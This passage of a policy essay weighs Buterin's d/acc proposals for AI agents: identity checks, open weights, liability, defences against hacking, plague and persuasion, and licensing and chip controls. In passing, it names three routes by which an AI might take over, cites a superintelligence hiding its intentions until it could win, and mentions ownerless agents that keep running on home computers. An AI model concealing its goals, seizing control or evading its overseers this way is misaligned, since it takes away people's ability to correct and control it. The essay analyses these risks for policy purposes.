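People would also lose some privacy under these checks. Agents can impersonate people, so a website that wanted to turn away unregistered agents might have to ask every visitor for identification, which Buterin already fears as a side effect of developer liability. Car number plates suggest a compromise, since they let the police trace a car without revealing its owner to other drivers. Cryptography could likewise let an agent prove that a registered person is responsible for it while keeping that person's name encrypted. But somebody has to hold the key to the encrypted names,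 and unless several independent bodies share it, the holder becomes the kind of central authority that d/acc is meant to avoid.

### Why d/acc supporters want open models anyway

Buterin wrote in November 2026 that he sympathises with open-weight laboratories in China and elsewhere. According to EconoTimes, his reasons are that published weights reduce the closed laboratories' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. Much of the industry also supports open weights. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argue that open weights give Americans greater control over the technology they rely on.

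The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that during the Hugging Face break-in, the company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

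Open weights also undermine the alternatives to licensing that d/acc supporters prefer. Liability works only when the defendant can pay, and a pledge is easiest to keep when few developers have to join. Publishing a strong model lets thousands more people, many of them poor or anonymous, build agents with it. Buterin's proposed "tax" on control makes this worse, because a developer that publishes its weights gives up control and would presumably owe less in the cases where victims are least likely to find anyone else to pay.

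One option is to publish only models that are not dangerous. Anthropic has said it supports open models without dangerous capabilities. But the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander's August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. After that, a d/acc supporter will have to decide whether concentrated power is more dangerous than uncontrolled agents. Buterin seems to fear concentrated power more, which is reasonable, but it means accepting that many people will ignore the tool-only norm.

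### Will the defences be ready?

Buterin answers that liability and the soft pause only need to allow time to build better defences. His estimate that laptops trail supercomputers by about five years now looks too high, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card reached the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

Buterin names three ways an AI might take over, each of which needs its own defence. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another.

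Defence against a plague has an advantage over abstention because it can work even when many people don't cooperate. Buterin imagines an outbreak in which air filters slow the virus, and 60 per cent of people wear masks when a pocket tester detects it and stay at home if they are infected. If each case would cause two more with the filters alone, and the precautions prevent 60 per cent of those infections, each case causes only 0.8 new ones and the outbreak dies out. But the filters and testers have to be in place before the outbreak, and Buterin set his story in 2042.

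Computer security would need software with far fewer flaws, faster updates and new encryption, and defenders are already late. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect defenders to benefit two to three years after attackers start automating. A lead of six or seven months over open models covers only a fraction of that gap. Epoch AI found that an open model could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

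In early December 2026, American security agencies and eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, called for a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. That lead gives defenders a head start, but replacing encryption across the internet normally takes years.

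It is harder to say when defences against persuasion would be ready. Buterin points to prediction markets and to Community Notes, which lets users of a social network attach corrections to misleading posts. Neither comes with a test of whether it could withstand a very persuasive AI.

If the defences are late, society will have to react to harm after it happens. Alexander thinks reacting would be good enough for most misuse of open models. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that a couple of deaths would be enough for governments to ban everything. He makes an exception for a takeover by a superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it could win. He also admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that the small warning attack might never come.

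Another weakness in his argument is that a ban after the first disaster would stop the next model but leave every copy of the last one in circulation, since, as AISI stresses, nobody can recall published weights. That may be tolerable if the old copies could only cause disasters of the same size, but not if people could make them much more dangerous with better harnesses and further training.

### Would licensing reach any further?

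Licensing has one clear advantage over liability for open models, because a licensor can refuse permission before publication, while a court acts only after the weights have spread. Tech Policy Press has published an argument for extending compulsory safety reviews to open models and banning those that fail. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread worldwide in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate users. This is a strong objection to a ban on downloading a Chinese model, but a weak one to a rule that stops Amazon from publishing a new model. Even a ban that stopped only legitimate users would prevent many ordinary accidents, because most users are legitimate.

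The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review does not yet cover open models.

Licensing would help little in the other hard cases. An American licensor could keep a foreign laboratory's paid service out of the country, as the judge in New Orleans did with plasterboard, but it could not stop the laboratory from building agents at home. If an agent had no owner, nobody would apply for its licence. Armies would probably be exempt, just as the navy's submarine reactors need no licence from the federal nuclear regulator.

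Chip controls could reach further, because laboratories, armies and ownerless agents all need computing power. But even Buterin's soft pause would not cover consumer hardware, so an agent that somebody has already moved to a home computer would keep running.
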